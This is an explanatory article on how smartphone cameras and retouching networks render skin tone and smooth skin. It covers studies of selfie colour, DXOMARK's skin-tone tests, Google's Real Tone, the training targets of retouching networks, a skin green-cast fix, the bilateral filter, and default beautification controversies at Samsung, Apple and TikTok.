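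Differences between the camera modes were not statistically significant. The averages ranged from 3.72 for the "natural" mode to 4.48 for the favourite phone, and no mode was best under every light. However, the test compared only 15 averages, one for each combination of mode and light, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Han and Kwak also compared the selfies with published skin measurements from Caucasian, Chinese, Kurdish, Thai and Korean people. The measured averages lay near L* 60 with a chroma of about 20. Skin in the selfies had a similar hue, but an L* of 70 to 80 and a chroma of 20 to 30. The phones made skin look as though it reflected about 1.4 to 2 times as much light as the measured averages, or half a stop to a full stop more. Han and Kwak suggest that phones may be designed to brighten and colour skin to meet users' expectations. The result fits the laboratory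 finding that people prefer more saturated skin, and it shows that phones still process skin when the retouching settings are off.

The comparison has serious limits, and Han and Kwak treat it only as context. The reference values came from other people under other conditions, not from the participants' own skin, and participants could wear make-up. The colours were also those shown on a wide-gamut monitor. Zeng found that such a screen makes skin more saturated than a standard screen does with the same file values, so the monitor may account for some of the extra chroma.

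The reference values, near 60, describe only fairly light skin, and the phone study does not show how the phones treat dark skin. In *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity*, the average L* of eight groups ranges from 39.6 for African participants to 63.5 for Japanese participants. Even the lightest group averaged well below 70, so the choice of reference group alone probably does not explain the gap.

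A larger Korean study, *Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology* (2025), compared photos of 965 people taken with a phone, a tablet and a digital single-lens reflex (DSLR) camera, which served as the reference. Skin was darker on the phone, averaging L* 60.6 against 64.9 on the DSLR, and much less red and yellow. The average colour difference was 10.6 on a newer version of ΔE. However, the DSLR was not necessarily accurate. Its average b* was 29.1, far above the 16.7 that *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity* gives for Chinese participants' skin, while the phone's was around 14 or 15. The phone's duller colours may therefore be closer to real skin.

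For comparison, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) measured more than 1,700 volunteers with a colour meter and found an average ΔE of 3.5 between the left and right sides of the same person's face (*Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*). Switching from the DSLR to the phone changed skin colour by about three times as much, although the two studies used different versions of ΔE.

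### Satisfaction fell as skin darkened

The studies so far provide little evidence about how well phones serve people with dark skin. The best-known public test that addresses this is DXOMARK's *Smartphone portrait photography and skin-tone rendering study*, from summer 2023. DXOMARK, a French company that tests phone cameras, had professional photographers shoot 405 scenes with three flagship phones and a professional DSLR, for a total of 1,620 photos. The 123 panelists were the 83 people in the pictures, 30 professional photographers and 10 DXOMARK experts.

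DXOMARK's *Smartphone portrait photography and skin-tone rendering*, a companion article, describes the method's two steps. Panelists first chose the better of two photos. They then saw all four versions of a scene, without knowing which camera had taken each one, and marked any they would not post on social media. DXOMARK combined the answers into an index from 0, when more than half the panel rejected a photo, to 100, when nobody did, and considered a score of 70 satisfactory.

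Portraits scored 61 overall, 60 indoors and 57 at night. One phone reached 71, and the professional's edited photos averaged in the mid-70s (DXOMARK gives both 74 and 77). Panelists objected most to badly exposed faces, especially dark ones, but they did not always choose the brightest or most saturated version.

Satisfaction fell steadily as the model's skin got darker. This held for the models, the photographers and the DXOMARK experts, so it did not come from one group's taste. Errors of exposure and white balance were also more visible on darker skin. In one scene, panelists were satisfied with how one phone rendered both a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned model, while another phone underexposed the darker-skinned one. This supports DXOMARK's view that the phones' tuning was at fault.

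The panel was European and included few people with dark skin. DXOMARK reports that 8% of panelists had Fitzpatrick type V skin and 4% had type VI, but its figures for the six types add up to only 79%, so at least one must be wrong. The phones are also old now. DXOMARK also warns that the favourite version was not always the most natural or accurate one, so a maker that tuned its phones to this index would be aiming for what people prefer.

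A newer test covers many more phones but leaves out skin colour. For *Interpretable Face Contrast Modeling for Smartphone Portrait Rendering*, Cho, Pochon and colleagues (2026), a team partly from DXOMARK, used 29 phones to photograph two realistic mannequins with different skin tones under controlled lighting. Mannequins do not move or change in appearance, so most of the variation in the 508 pictures came from the phones and the light. In the same dim, backlit scene, one phone gave a face deep shadows and another gave it harsh skin texture.

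Trained experts then compared pairs of pictures about 20,000 times. They separately judged the contrast between light and dark parts of the face, within the eyes, and in fine skin detail. Two phones can therefore produce the same skin colour but give a face different depth and texture. The study does not show whether phones now satisfy dark-skinned people as well as light-skinned ones.

### What did Google's Real Tone change?

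Real Tone is Google's name for a set of camera changes that it introduced with the Pixel 6 in 2021 to improve photos of people of colour. Koenigsberger names several outside advisers, including Kira Kelly, Deun Ivory, Adrienne Raquel and Shayan Asgharnia, whom Google chose because they were known for beautiful and accurate pictures of communities of colour. With their help, the company added many more portraits of people of colour to the images that train its camera models. Some of the changes corrected clear errors, while others required a decision about how skin should look:

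| Part of the camera | What Google changed | Is there a right answer to test against? |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection | More varied faces and lighting in the training images | Yes, because a face is either in the picture or not |
| Stray light | A new algorithm to reduce its effect | Largely, because testers can photograph the same face without stray light |
| Blur | Sharper portraits through motion metering, a measurement of movement | Partly, because less blur can mean more noise |
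| White balance | New choices about rendering skin, made with the advisers | Partly, because a neutral result may not be the best-looking one |
| Exposure | Adjustments based on the advisers' feedback | Only with a separate measurement of the skin, and then someone must still choose a brightness for the screen |

Stray light reduces contrast more on darker skin. The two earlier faces reflect 36% and 9% of the light, and each has a shaded side a quarter as bright as its lit side. If stray light adds the equivalent of 2% everywhere, the lit side of the lighter face goes from 4 times as bright as the shaded side to about 3.5 times. On the darker face, it goes from 4 times to about 2.6, so the darker face looks flatter. An algorithm that removes this haze restores contrast that was there in real life.

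Exposure is harder to get right. Google says it wanted people of colour to appear "exactly as they really are", neither unnaturally dark nor unnaturally bright. But a camera measures only the light that reaches it, so it records the same brightness from a face that reflects 9% of the light as from a face that reflects 36% under a lamp a quarter as strong. The software has to estimate from the rest of the scene how much light the skin reflects.

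Google published little evidence that the changes worked. Koenigsberger reports that the advisers, who had helped to tune the Pixel 6, rated it best for people of colour in a survey of leading phone cameras. They judged skin tone, brightness, depth and detail. His announcement does not give the number of raters, the rival phones or the scores. The advisers' approval is still some evidence, since they knew the subject well and could have refused it, but it does not show how close the colours were to measured skin.

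Later versions still differ in how they render skin. A reviewer for Android Authority photographed the same concert with a Pixel 9 Pro XL and a Pixel 10 Pro XL. The older phone turned a yellow floodlight white and made the guitarist's skin pinkish. The newer one kept the light warm and, in the reviewer's opinion, got his skin right. A camera that applies one white balance to the whole frame has to compromise when a person and the background are under different lights. Software could correct the two separately, but someone would still have to decide how much of the coloured light to leave on the person's face.

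Real Tone therefore corrected some errors, but it also replaced some value judgments with others. Detecting more faces and reducing haze are improvements by almost any standard. For white balance and exposure, Google still relied on expert taste, as it had when its engineers tuned HDR+ by hand, but it now consulted experts who knew how cameras had failed people with darker skin. The new targets are not neutral, but the experts' knowledge is a good reason to trust them more than the old ones.

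Google's descriptions also combine accuracy with preference. In *Skin tone representation with Real Tone photography*, the company promises to show skin tones "beautifully and authentically". *Capture Stunning 50MP High-Res Portraits on Pixel 10 Pro* says that Real Tone optimises for individual skin tones, under a heading about making everyone look their best. When the most accurate picture of someone is not the most flattering, the camera can't achieve both aims. To find out which one it favours, testers would have to measure people's skin colour, photograph them with the phone's default settings and ask them which rendering they prefer.

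## How does a retouching network learn what looks better?

Google's advisers judged test pictures, and its engineers tuned the camera accordingly. A retouching network, a neural network trained to adjust a photo's colour, brightness and contrast, replaces much of this hand-tuning with examples. For each example, developers supply an input photo and a target that stands for the better version. Software compares the network's output with the target and calculates the difference as one number, the loss. The software then changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how the network alters a picture, to reduce the loss slightly. After many thousands of rounds, the network can retouch photos that were not among the examples.

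For a retouching network, "better" means closer to the training target, so choosing that target is a value judgment. Developers mostly use expert retouches, finished photos that they have damaged on purpose, or scores from human raters.

### Copying a retoucher

The standard collection of expert retouches is MIT-Adobe FiveK, from 2011. For *Learning Photographic Global Tonal Adjustment*, Bychkovsky, Paris and colleagues collected 5,000 raw photos and hired five photography students from an art school. Each student adjusted all 5,000 in Adobe Lightroom, with instructions to make them visually pleasing, "akin to a postcard".

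The students often disagreed. Their versions of one photo ranged from a sunset mood to a daylight look. On average, their versions differed from the originals by 5.5 CIELAB units and from each other by 3.3, with differences between versions reaching 23.5. Bychkovsky and colleagues conclude that there is "no single good answer".

Suppose one retoucher renders a face at L* 55 and another at L* 65, and a network that gives one output per photo is trained on both versions with a squared-difference loss. If the network has no information about whose version to produce, its best output is L* 60, which neither retoucher chose. Researchers usually avoid this by training on one person's work. Bychkovsky and colleagues used Retoucher C in their main test because viewers in a user study ranked that student highly, and later researchers also used C. Goyal, Ruiz and Meisami (2026) note in *ATune* that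 networks trained on FiveK usually learn from "expert C" alone and so reproduce that person's style. Researchers also tend to score the networks by how closely they match C's versions, so a picture that viewers like more can get a lower score.

Because FiveK contains few portraits, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) bought 11,161 raw portraits from photographers, studios and paid image sites for *PPR10K*. Three retouchers with more than five years' experience each edited every portrait, and a fourth expert checked the results. The retouchers had to meet the standards of professional portrait studios and please "common people", but the retouchers themselves decided what those people would like. One type of network produced colours that differed from the first retoucher's by an average ΔE of about 14 after training on FiveK, and about 7 after training on PPR10K.

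### Repairing photos damaged on purpose

Expert edits are expensive, and FiveK and PPR10K together contain only 16,161 originals. Good finished photos are plentiful, but they rarely come with an unedited version. Park, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Distort-and-Recover*, got round this by making the worse version themselves:

1. They took a good photo from a source such as a stock photo site.
2. Software randomly distorted its brightness, contrast and colours, by 10 to 20 CIELAB units.
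3. The network adjusted the distorted copy in small steps, for instance by raising contrast by 5%.
4. It earned a reward for each step that brought the copy closer to the original photo.

No one retouches photos for the training, but the originals still reflect people's taste. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their reference photos contain other people's retouching or selection, and they found that networks trained on different styles of photo learned different styles. If stock photographers have already lightened or smoothed a face, that version becomes the network's target. The developers' choice of damage also matters, because the network is trained to undo only the faults they simulate.

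Goyal and colleagues at Adobe recently applied this approach to 10 million stock photos. They made five damaged copies of each, with two or three faults per copy, such as haze, a colour tint or too much sharpening. Their network learns how to change 13 properties of the whole picture, including brightness and tint, to raise its quality. The target is an automatic quality score, set by default as high as that of the top 1% of the collection. It therefore depends on the photographers, whoever selected photos for the collection, and the scoring software.

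Automatic scores only imperfectly predict which edits people prefer. Goyal and colleagues compared their new network's edits with those of two networks trained on experts' work, using photos from the collections on which those two had trained. The new network did better on eight of nine automatic scores, but human raters chose its edits 46.3% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The best of the nine scores agreed with the majority of raters on 64.0% of pairs. A single rater agreed with the majority of the others only slightly more often, 67.3% of the time.

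### Learning from ratings

Ratings let a network learn from bad versions as well as good ones. For *Quality-guided Skin Tone Enhancement for Portrait Photography*, Gao, Duan and colleagues (2024) worked with staff of the phone maker Transsion to build a collection of portraits rated for skin colour. They started with 85 portraits, varied a* and b* at random and left lightness unchanged, as Zeng did. They then picked 13 variants of each portrait by eye, 1,105 in total. Twenty people with photography expertise, who were shown only the face, compared each variant with the original and rated it from −2.5 (much worse) to 2.5 (much better).

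Some raters are more generous than others, so Gao and colleagues first put the ratings on a common scale:

z = (rating − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

If a rater's average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, a rating of 1.5 becomes a z-score of 1. The researchers rejected one rater whose answers differed too much from the others' and removed outlying ratings. They then converted the z-scores to a scale centred on 50 and averaged them over the remaining raters. During training, the network was given an original photo and a score, and had to produce the variant that received that score. To enhance a new photo, a user asks for a high score.

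The raters' taste is only part of this target. Gao and colleagues had already discarded some strongly coloured variants because opinions on such pictures vary widely, even though they expected some raters to like them. Averaging then hides much of the remaining disagreement. A variant that half the raters love and half hate scores about the same as one that everybody finds unremarkable. Human ratings still worked better than an automatic substitute, with which some faces turned a darker orange as the requested score rose.

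AI models now do some of the rating. *BeautyGRPO* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the phone maker vivo and Sun Yat-sen University, argues that copying reference retouches ties a network to particular styles. The team collected 10,000 pairs of portraits. Three AI models, including GPT-4o, scored each pair first, trained annotators checked the scores, and senior experts settled disagreements. The team trained a reward model to predict these preferences, then trained the retouching network to earn high rewards from it. The five criteria were skin smoothing, blemish removal, texture, clarity and preservation of identity. The choice of criteria is also a value judgment, since this list treats blemish removal as part of a good portrait and leaves out accurate skin colour.

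### A green cast that nobody chose

A network can also learn something that nobody likes. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Skin-Tone Color Casts in Ultra-Lightweight Photo Retouching Networks*, Lee (2026) studied a network with 6,825 parameters, small enough to run quickly on a phone. It applies one colour adjustment to the whole picture, based on how many pixels have each level of red, green and blue. Two pixels of the same colour always get the same change, whether they belong to a face or a wall.

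Lee, of the South Korean company SNOW Corporation, trained a retouching network to restore 155,792 good pictures after randomly changing their brightness, contrast, saturation and white balance. To test it, Lee made 70 clean portraits too bright and less saturated, ran them through the network and compared the results with the originals. Lee flagged a portrait as having turned green if its green channel had risen by more than a set amount relative to the average of red and blue.

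It flagged 52 of the 70. The shift was mostly in the skin, where a* was 7.0 units lower than in the originals, compared with 0.8 elsewhere. The original skin in Lee's larger set of portraits averaged about 16 in a*, so a drop of 7 leaves it less red than it should be, but not green.

The usual quality scores did not reveal this. One of them is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB), where a higher number means a closer match. For colour values from 0 to 1, it is:

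PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

Suppose skin fills a tenth of a picture whose mean squared error is 100, and a consistent colour shift of 7 units adds 49 to the squared error on the skin. The mean over the whole picture rises only to 104.9, and PSNR falls by about 0.2 dB. Squaring also removes the sign of each error, so a consistent green shift gets the same score as random errors of the same size.

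Lee first tried to remove the cast by adding a penalty on the picture's average green error, and then by penalising green on skin alone:

| Training | Portraits flagged green | Mean change in skin a* | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 52 of 70 | −7.02 | 17.39 dB |
| With a penalty on average green | 57 of 70 | −7.73 | 17.61 dB |
| With a penalty on skin pixels | 1 of 70 | +0.13 | 16.90 dB |

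PSNR ranks the three versions in the reverse order of how good their skin colour is, so a developer who relied on it would have picked the one with the greenest skin.

Lee attributes the first penalty's failure to its use of an average. The network can lower the average by adding magenta to the background, which offsets the green on the skin but leaves the skin green. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the flag is also based on an average over the whole picture, so the flags would have disappeared if the network had fully offset the green in the test portraits.

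### The penalty on skin pixels

The successful penalty first measures how much greener each pixel is than the original:

g = ΔG − (ΔR + ΔB) / 2

It then averages the excess over the skin:

L_skin = Σ(M × max(0, g)) / (ΣM + ε)

- **ΔR, ΔG and ΔB** are the network's output minus the original at that pixel, in red, green and blue.
- **g** is positive if the pixel has become greener and negative if it has become more magenta.
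- **max(0, g)** keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so the penalty applies only to excess green.
- **M** is 1 for a skin pixel and 0 for any other. Software finds skin in the original photo by a fixed range of colours.
- **ΣM** is the number of skin pixels, so a large face does not count for more than a small one.
- **ε** is a tiny number that prevents division by zero when a picture contains no skin.

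For example, a skin pixel might have an original RGB value of (0.80, 0.60, 0.50). If the network outputs (0.74, 0.62, 0.50), the changes are −0.06, +0.02 and 0, so g = 0.02 − (−0.06 + 0) / 2 = 0.05. If it outputs (0.84, 0.58, 0.50) instead, g is −0.04 and the penalty is zero. A magenta wall cannot offset a green cheek because the sum excludes the wall. A magenta forehead cannot offset it either, because negative values count as zero.

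Lee multiplied this penalty by 5 and added it to the usual loss. The finished network is no larger and does not need to find skin to retouch a photo. The result also held on 500 portraits from another collection, where the share flagged as green fell from 64.4% to 0.8%.

Focusing on skin was not enough to remove the cast. When Lee tried penalties that treated green and magenta errors alike, 39 to 59 of the 70 portraits still had it, depending on the version. A loss modelled on PPR10K's, which gives extra weight to all skin errors, made skin colour more accurate overall but left 54 portraits flagged.

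### The cost of removing the cast

The new penalty moves the a* of skin by a nearly constant amount, about 7 units towards magenta on the damaged portraits, rather than restoring each person's true skin colour. This cancels the green shift on average, but the total colour error on skin barely changed, falling from 13.2 to 12.9 on a newer version of ΔE. Most of the remaining error was in lightness, and the error in b* grew.

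Photos that were fine to begin with came out worse. On undamaged portraits, the first network had shifted the a* of skin by −1.5, and the corrected one shifted it by +4.4, a larger error in the opposite direction. The total colour error on skin rose from 5.6 to 6.4. A weaker penalty would have reduced this side effect but left more of the cast:

| Weight of the penalty | Damaged portraits flagged green | Shift in skin a* on clean portraits |
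|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 70 | +1.4 |
| 2 | 8 of 70 | +2.7 |
| 5 | 1 of 70 | +4.2 |

Choosing the penalty's weight is another value judgment. A strong penalty suits an app that mostly repairs badly exposed photos, but it could make skin look worse for users whose photos are already good.

Even an average over skin alone can hide errors. In the 70 corrected portraits, the mean shift in skin a* was close to zero, but skin was still 2.5 units too green where the test had pushed at least one colour channel to its maximum value, and 6.1 units too magenta elsewhere. Lee recommends reporting the signed change in skin a* alongside the count of green portraits, which does not include magenta errors. These results suggest that developers should also report the total colour error on skin, and test clean and damaged photos separately.

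### Which skin tones did it affect?

The cast appeared on light, medium and dark skin, most often on light skin. Lee also ran the test on all 70,000 portraits in the FFHQ collection:

| Skin in the original photo | Flagged in the 70-portrait test | Flagged among 70,000 portraits | Flagged among 70,000 after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 5 of 11 | 56.2% | 2.8% |
| Medium | 22 of 32 | 64.1% | 1.2% |
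| Light | 25 of 27 | 83.7% | 4.0% |

The cast is therefore an unintended default, not evidence of bias against one group. Part of the difference between groups comes from the test, which overexposed light skin more. The groups are also approximate, because Lee sorted faces by brightness in the photo, which depends on the lighting as well as the person.

The side effect of the correction was less even across skin tones. On clean photos, dark skin ended up the most magenta, with a shift of +6.0 in a*. The correction moved dark skin slightly less than light skin, but the first network had rendered dark skin almost correctly, so there was little green to cancel. A developer who only counted green portraits would have seen an improvement for every group.

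### Where the cast came from

A later analysis found that the network mostly fails to restore colour that the damage removed, whereas Lee's earlier draft had described the network as adding the green itself. When Lee repeated the test without the extra brightness, so that no channel reached its maximum, the damage lowered the a* of skin by 6.5 units. Reversing the damage exactly would have recovered all of this, but the network's output was still 6.2 units too low. On clean photos, the network does add a shift of its own, turning skin slightly towards yellow.

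The training method seems at least partly responsible for the green cast. Lee trained the same type of network on the same FiveK targets twice, first with the real raw photos as inputs and then with artificially damaged copies of the targets. The second version made skin greener by about 3.7 units of a* in all three repetitions. But a single trial on portraits derived from PPR10K gave the opposite result, so Lee limits the conclusion to FiveK. A larger network, with 1.77 million parameters, still produced a weaker cast in 51 of 70 portraits. The reason this training leaves skin short of colour is still unknown.

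### Why PIQ23 has no colour ratings

Lee could measure the cast by comparing each damaged portrait with its original, but people who rate phone photos of strangers have no original to compare them with. Chahine, Calarasanu and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem at DXOMARK when they built PIQ23, the collection of 5,116 portraits from about 100 phones described in *An Image Quality Assessment Dataset for Portraits*. More than 30 experts compared pairs of portraits of the same scene and chose the better one in each pair.

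The experts also compared colour, but their instructions did not ask them to assess skin tone. Chahine and colleagues explain that raters cannot know a person's real skin tone, or how much light the skin reflects, without a reference image of that person. They also say that good skin tone rendering is hard to define and "prone to subjectivity", and suggest comparing each portrait with pictures of the same person under several controlled lights. They dropped the colour ratings because the results were too uncertain, and published ratings for facial detail, exposure of the face and overall quality.

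Leaving out a skin tone score was more honest than publishing one that raters had no sound way to give. However, the instructions for overall quality list skin tone as an essential factor, so the experts' guesses about it can still affect the overall score. A network trained on that score could learn those guesses, and developers would have no separate skin tone rating to check them against.

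## How does automatic skin smoothing work, and when was it applied without asking?

Skin smoothing can be done with a short formula and no training examples. The formula averages each pixel of a face with nearby pixels that look similar, which fades fine texture and small marks but keeps strong edges, such as those around the eyes and lips, sharp. Between 2016 and 2025, users of Samsung phones, the iPhone XS, TikTok and YouTube complained that software had smoothed or reshaped faces without their permission. Samsung had shipped phones with a beauty filter, which alters a face towards a preset ideal, switched on by default. The iPhone XS most likely smoothed skin as a side effect of noise reduction. TikTok acknowledged a fault, and YouTube was testing software meant to make videos clearer.

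### The bilateral filter

An ordinary blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. It removes freckles, but it also mixes the dark pixels of an eyelash with the skin beside them, so the whole face goes soft. The bilateral filter avoids this by also giving more weight to neighbours that are similar to the pixel being replaced. Tomasi and Manduchi (1998) named the method in *Bilateral Filtering for Gray and Color Images*. Portrait photographers often smooth skin with a version of it, Photoshop's "surface blur" tool, according to the survey *Bilateral Filtering* (Paris, Kornprobst and colleagues, 2008).

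The filter calculates the new brightness of a pixel p like this:

new I(p) = (1 / W) × Σ G(distance from p to q, σs) × G(I(p) − I(q), σr) × I(q)

G(d, σ) = exp(−d² / (2σ²))

- **q** stands for each pixel in the area around p, including p itself.
- **I** is the brightness of a pixel, here from 0 to 255.
- **σs** sets how far the filter reaches across the picture.
- **σr** is the tolerance, which sets how much a neighbour may differ in brightness and still count.
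- **W** is the sum of all the weights, so the result stays a proper average.

Because the formula multiplies the two weights, a neighbour counts only if it is both close and similar.

Suppose the tolerance is 20 levels, the skin has a brightness of 160 and a freckle 148. The difference is 12 levels, so when the filter recalculates the freckle, neighbouring skin gets a similarity weight of exp(−144 / 800) ≈ 0.84. An eyelash with a brightness of 70 differs from the skin by 90 levels, so the skin gets a weight of exp(−8,100 / 800) ≈ 0.00004 and has almost no effect on the eyelash.

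How far the freckle fades also depends on its size. If its own pixels hold a fifth of the distance weight and the surrounding skin holds the rest, its new brightness is:

(0.2 × 148 + 0.8 × 0.84 × 160) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.84) ≈ 157

The freckle is now about 3 levels darker than the skin instead of 12. The same calculation with other tolerances gives these results:

| Mark | Original difference from skin | After filtering, tolerance 5 | Tolerance 20 | Tolerance 40 |
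|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freckle | 12 levels | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Mole | 45 levels | 45 | 34 | 14 |
| Eyelash | 90 levels | 90 | 90 | 68 |

The tolerance therefore determines what counts as a blemish. At 5, the filter leaves most of the freckle visible. At 40, it removes most of the mole's contrast and starts to weaken the eyelash. The formula also treats a pimple that will be gone in a week the same as a freckle someone has had since childhood, if the two have the same size and contrast.

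Engineers who use the filter only to reduce noise can base its tolerance on a measurement. Paris and colleagues cite a recommendation for setting the tolerance to 1.95 times the local noise level. Cosmetic smoothing has no such measurement, so someone has to choose the tolerance by taste.

A fixed tolerance can also treat skin tones unequally. Suppose a mark's pixel values are 7% lower than the surrounding skin's. The difference is 14 levels on light skin with a brightness of 200, but 7 on dark skin with a brightness of 100. With a tolerance of 10 and the same share of distance weight as before, the filter removes about 60% of the mark's contrast on the light skin and 76% on the dark skin. A developer who tuned the filter on light faces would smooth darker faces more than intended. Scaling the tolerance to the skin's brightness would prevent this.

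Paris and colleagues show that running the filter several times turns a picture into nearly flat patches with crisp borders, like a cartoon. Even a single pass can sharpen some edges that should be gradual.

Many pictures need smooth skin and sharp hair at once, so some software finds the skin first. *A guided edge-aware smoothing-sharpening filter based on patch interpolation model* (2021) describes a method that marks each pixel as skin or not, then gently smooths the skin and sharpens everything else.

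### Lightening and reshaping

Beauty software often lightens skin when it smooths it. *Facial Makeup Transfer Combining Illumination Transfer* (2019) describes software that copies make-up from one face to another, starting with "whitening and smoothing". The whitening adjusts the balance of red, green and blue separately in the shadows, mid-tones and highlights, and a bilateral filter smooths the skin. The whitening lightens the face even if the exposure was right, whereas a camera that brightens an underexposed face is correcting an error.

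To reshape a face, software first locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and points along the jaw. It then moves some of them and stretches or squeezes the picture in between. To slim a face by 5%, for instance, it would take a jaw point that is 200 pixels from the centre line and move it 10 pixels inwards.

Some face reshaping corrects distortion from the camera lens. The front camera of Samsung's Galaxy S7 had a wide-angle lens that could distort faces near the edge of the picture, and Samsung's support page *Galaxy S7/S7 edge* explains how to turn on "shape correction" to counteract this. SamMobile reported that the same camera also offered "slim face" and "large eyes" controls. A tester could check shape correction against the person's real face, but the other two controls deliberately depart from that face, so they can only be judged by an idea of what looks attractive.

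### Samsung's beauty level 8

In 2016, the British writer Mel Wells took a selfie with her new Galaxy S7 and found that her freckles were missing from the photo. The front camera was set to "Beauty level 8". Digiday's *Instagram influencer slams Samsung for default airbrushing lens* reports that the setting had also whitened her skin. Wells posted a before-and-after comparison to her 20,000 Instagram followers, and the post drew 1,500 comments, which were mixed.

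Users could turn the filter off, and some people asked Wells why she hadn't. She replied that editing your own photo afterwards is one thing, but "it's another thing for the manufacturer to do it for us", according to Mic's *Author Mel Wells Calls Out Samsung for Automatically Airbrushing User's Selfies*. Android Authority's *Samsung thinks you aren’t pretty enough, airbrushes selfies automatically* reports that she was bothered that every new owner who opened the front camera would get the filter. She did not object to Samsung offering it.

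Samsung told Mic that the beauty setting was one "that we know our customers love" and that they could turn it on or completely off. This did not answer her complaint, because customers who love a filter would turn it on themselves. Its popularity is a reason to include it, but only a weak reason to turn it on for everyone. Still, Samsung labelled the effect, gave it a level and let users remove it, which Apple did not do when iPhone users made a similar complaint two years later.

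### Did the iPhone XS have a hidden beauty filter?

In late September 2018, soon after the iPhone XS and XS Max went on sale, owners noticed that selfies made their skin look unusually smooth. A comparison posted on Reddit spread widely on 25 September. The next day Lewis Hilsenteger, who runs the YouTube channel Unbox Therapy, published a video describing a "secret beauty mode". People soon called the affair "Beautygate".

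The camera app had no beauty setting to turn off. Hilsenteger found that the smoothing remained when he switched off Smart HDR, a new feature that merges several frames taken at different exposures and had seemed the likely cause. PetaPixel's *‘Beautygate’* also reports that in the site's own tests the smoothing either appeared only when the camera detected a face or was stronger when it did. One user posted two selfies against a white wall and said that her skin tone changed when the phone recognised her face.

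Lux, the company behind the camera app Halide, rejected the charge. In Lux's *iPhone XS* (2018), it gave two other reasons for the smooth look:

- **More noise reduction.** The XS preferred shorter exposures than the iPhone X, so that it could take a rapid burst of frames without blur. In one comparison, the X exposed for 1/60 of a second and the XS for 1/120. Half the time means half the light and a noisier frame, so the software had to remove more noise, and it removed some fine detail too.
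- **Less local contrast.** Merging exposures darkens highlights and lifts shadows. Pores and wrinkles are visible because one side catches the light and the other is in shadow, so skin looks smoother when that difference shrinks, even if the detail is still there.

Lux photographed a lemon, coarse paper and faces and found the same level of smoothing in all of them. It also found that wood grain and cats came out softer in the dark. Lux thought the effect was strongest in selfies because the front camera's tiny sensor collects little light.

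Noise reduction with a bilateral filter could be mistaken for a beauty filter. If a dim selfie has noise of about 10 levels, the recommended tolerance is 1.95 × 10, or about 20, which nearly erased the freckle in the earlier example. In good light, with noise of 2 levels, the tolerance would be about 4 and the freckle would remain. Apple has not said that it used this filter, but other noise reduction filters also remove skin texture along with noise.

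The Loop's *iOS 12.1 will improve selfie quality on the iPhone XS and XR* (2018) quotes The Verge's report of Apple's later explanation. Smart HDR builds its picture on one base frame, and a bug made it choose the wrong one for selfies. According to 9to5Mac, which quotes the same report, the phone sometimes picked a frame with a slow shutter speed instead of a fast one that would freeze motion and preserve detail. Apple had always insisted that it did not use beautification filters.

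Apple released the fix in iOS 12.1 on 30 October 2018. Its *About iOS 12 Updates* says only that the phones had not always selected the sharpest reference frame in front-facing photos. MacRumors' *iOS 12.1 Addresses Two Major iPhone XS/XR Issues* (2018) links this note to the complaints about smooth skin.

AppleInsider ran the best test of these explanations after the update, comparing two iPhone XS Max phones, one with the old software and one with the new. In dim light, the old software blurred pores and facial hair. The new software kept them but left more noise, which was easiest to see on the wall behind the person. With the person in front of a window, the two pictures were almost the same.

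Both results favour noise reduction as the explanation. A filter aimed at skin should have left the wall unchanged, and it would probably have smoothed faces in bright light too. PetaPixel's finding about face detection is harder to explain, and it conflicts with Lux's lemon test. Neither PetaPixel nor Lux published measurements that could settle the disagreement. But detecting a face can change a picture without any beauty filter. Google's HDR+, for example, gives faces extra weight when it sets the exposure, and changing the exposure changes the amount of noise. PetaPixel also considered noise reduction a likely explanation.

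The bug made the result worse than Apple intended, but the smoothing still involved a value judgment because engineers had decided how much noise to remove. Lux described a choice between too much smoothness and a photo with noise and unflattering light, and thought it logical for a first version to "err on the side of smoothness". The update moved that balance towards detail.

It also made little difference to users whether Apple had meant to beautify them. The Next Web's *Here’s why your iPhone XS selfies look a bit too smooth* (2018) accepted Lux's explanation but objected that nobody had told users about the effect and that the standard camera app didn't let them choose a more detailed picture. It noted that Android phones had smoothed faces for years, but their owners could switch that off. The photographer Abdul Dremali, whose comparison had gone viral, emailed Apple's chief executive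 to complain. He said the company then phoned to tell him it was working on a fix. Most owners waited about five weeks for the update.

### TikTok changed faces with no filter switched on

In 2021, some TikTok users on Android phones found that the app was reshaping their faces without a beauty filter turned on. One said in a video that this was not what they looked like and that they did not know how to turn the effect off. Others tested their phones by passing a hand over their face. Some saw no change, while others discovered that the app had been altering their face, Dazed reported that June. Some also said their skin looked different.

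The hand test probably worked because reshaping depends on facial landmarks. When a hand covers enough of the face, the software can no longer detect them and briefly shows the camera's original image.

MIT Technology Review contacted TikTok about the effect, and according to Dazed it seemed to stop two days later. TikTok acknowledged that there had been an issue. Unlike the iPhone's skin smoothing, TikTok's effect could not have been a side effect of noise reduction, which can soften skin but cannot change the shape of a jaw. Someone had to build the reshaping software on purpose, so if there was an accident, it was that the software ran for people who had not chosen it.

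Two years later, a default in the same app drew similar complaints. A creator named Palermino, who sells beauty products and says she never uses filters in her videos, found that TikTok was retouching her. According to The Daily Dot, the app smoothed her skin, whitened her teeth and lightened the dark circles under her eyes. The Daily Dot's reporter updated the app and saw no such effect. PetaPixel's *TikToker Notices Something Strange About Her Face in the App’s Camera* (2023) reports that Palermino removed the retouching in the settings. TikTok did not respond to a request for comment from the news site In The Know.

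She sells skincare, so viewers may take her face as evidence of what her products do. If the app smooths her skin by default without her knowledge, she unintentionally misleads her customers.

Amy Niu, who studied the effects of beauty filters as a doctoral student, said that the cameras of WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, apply them by default, according to the University of Wisconsin's *TikTok Added Beauty Filters to Videos Without Telling Users*. Users of these apps may expect some retouching, but the apps' makers still choose the ideal of beauty that the filters apply.

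### YouTube altered videos after upload

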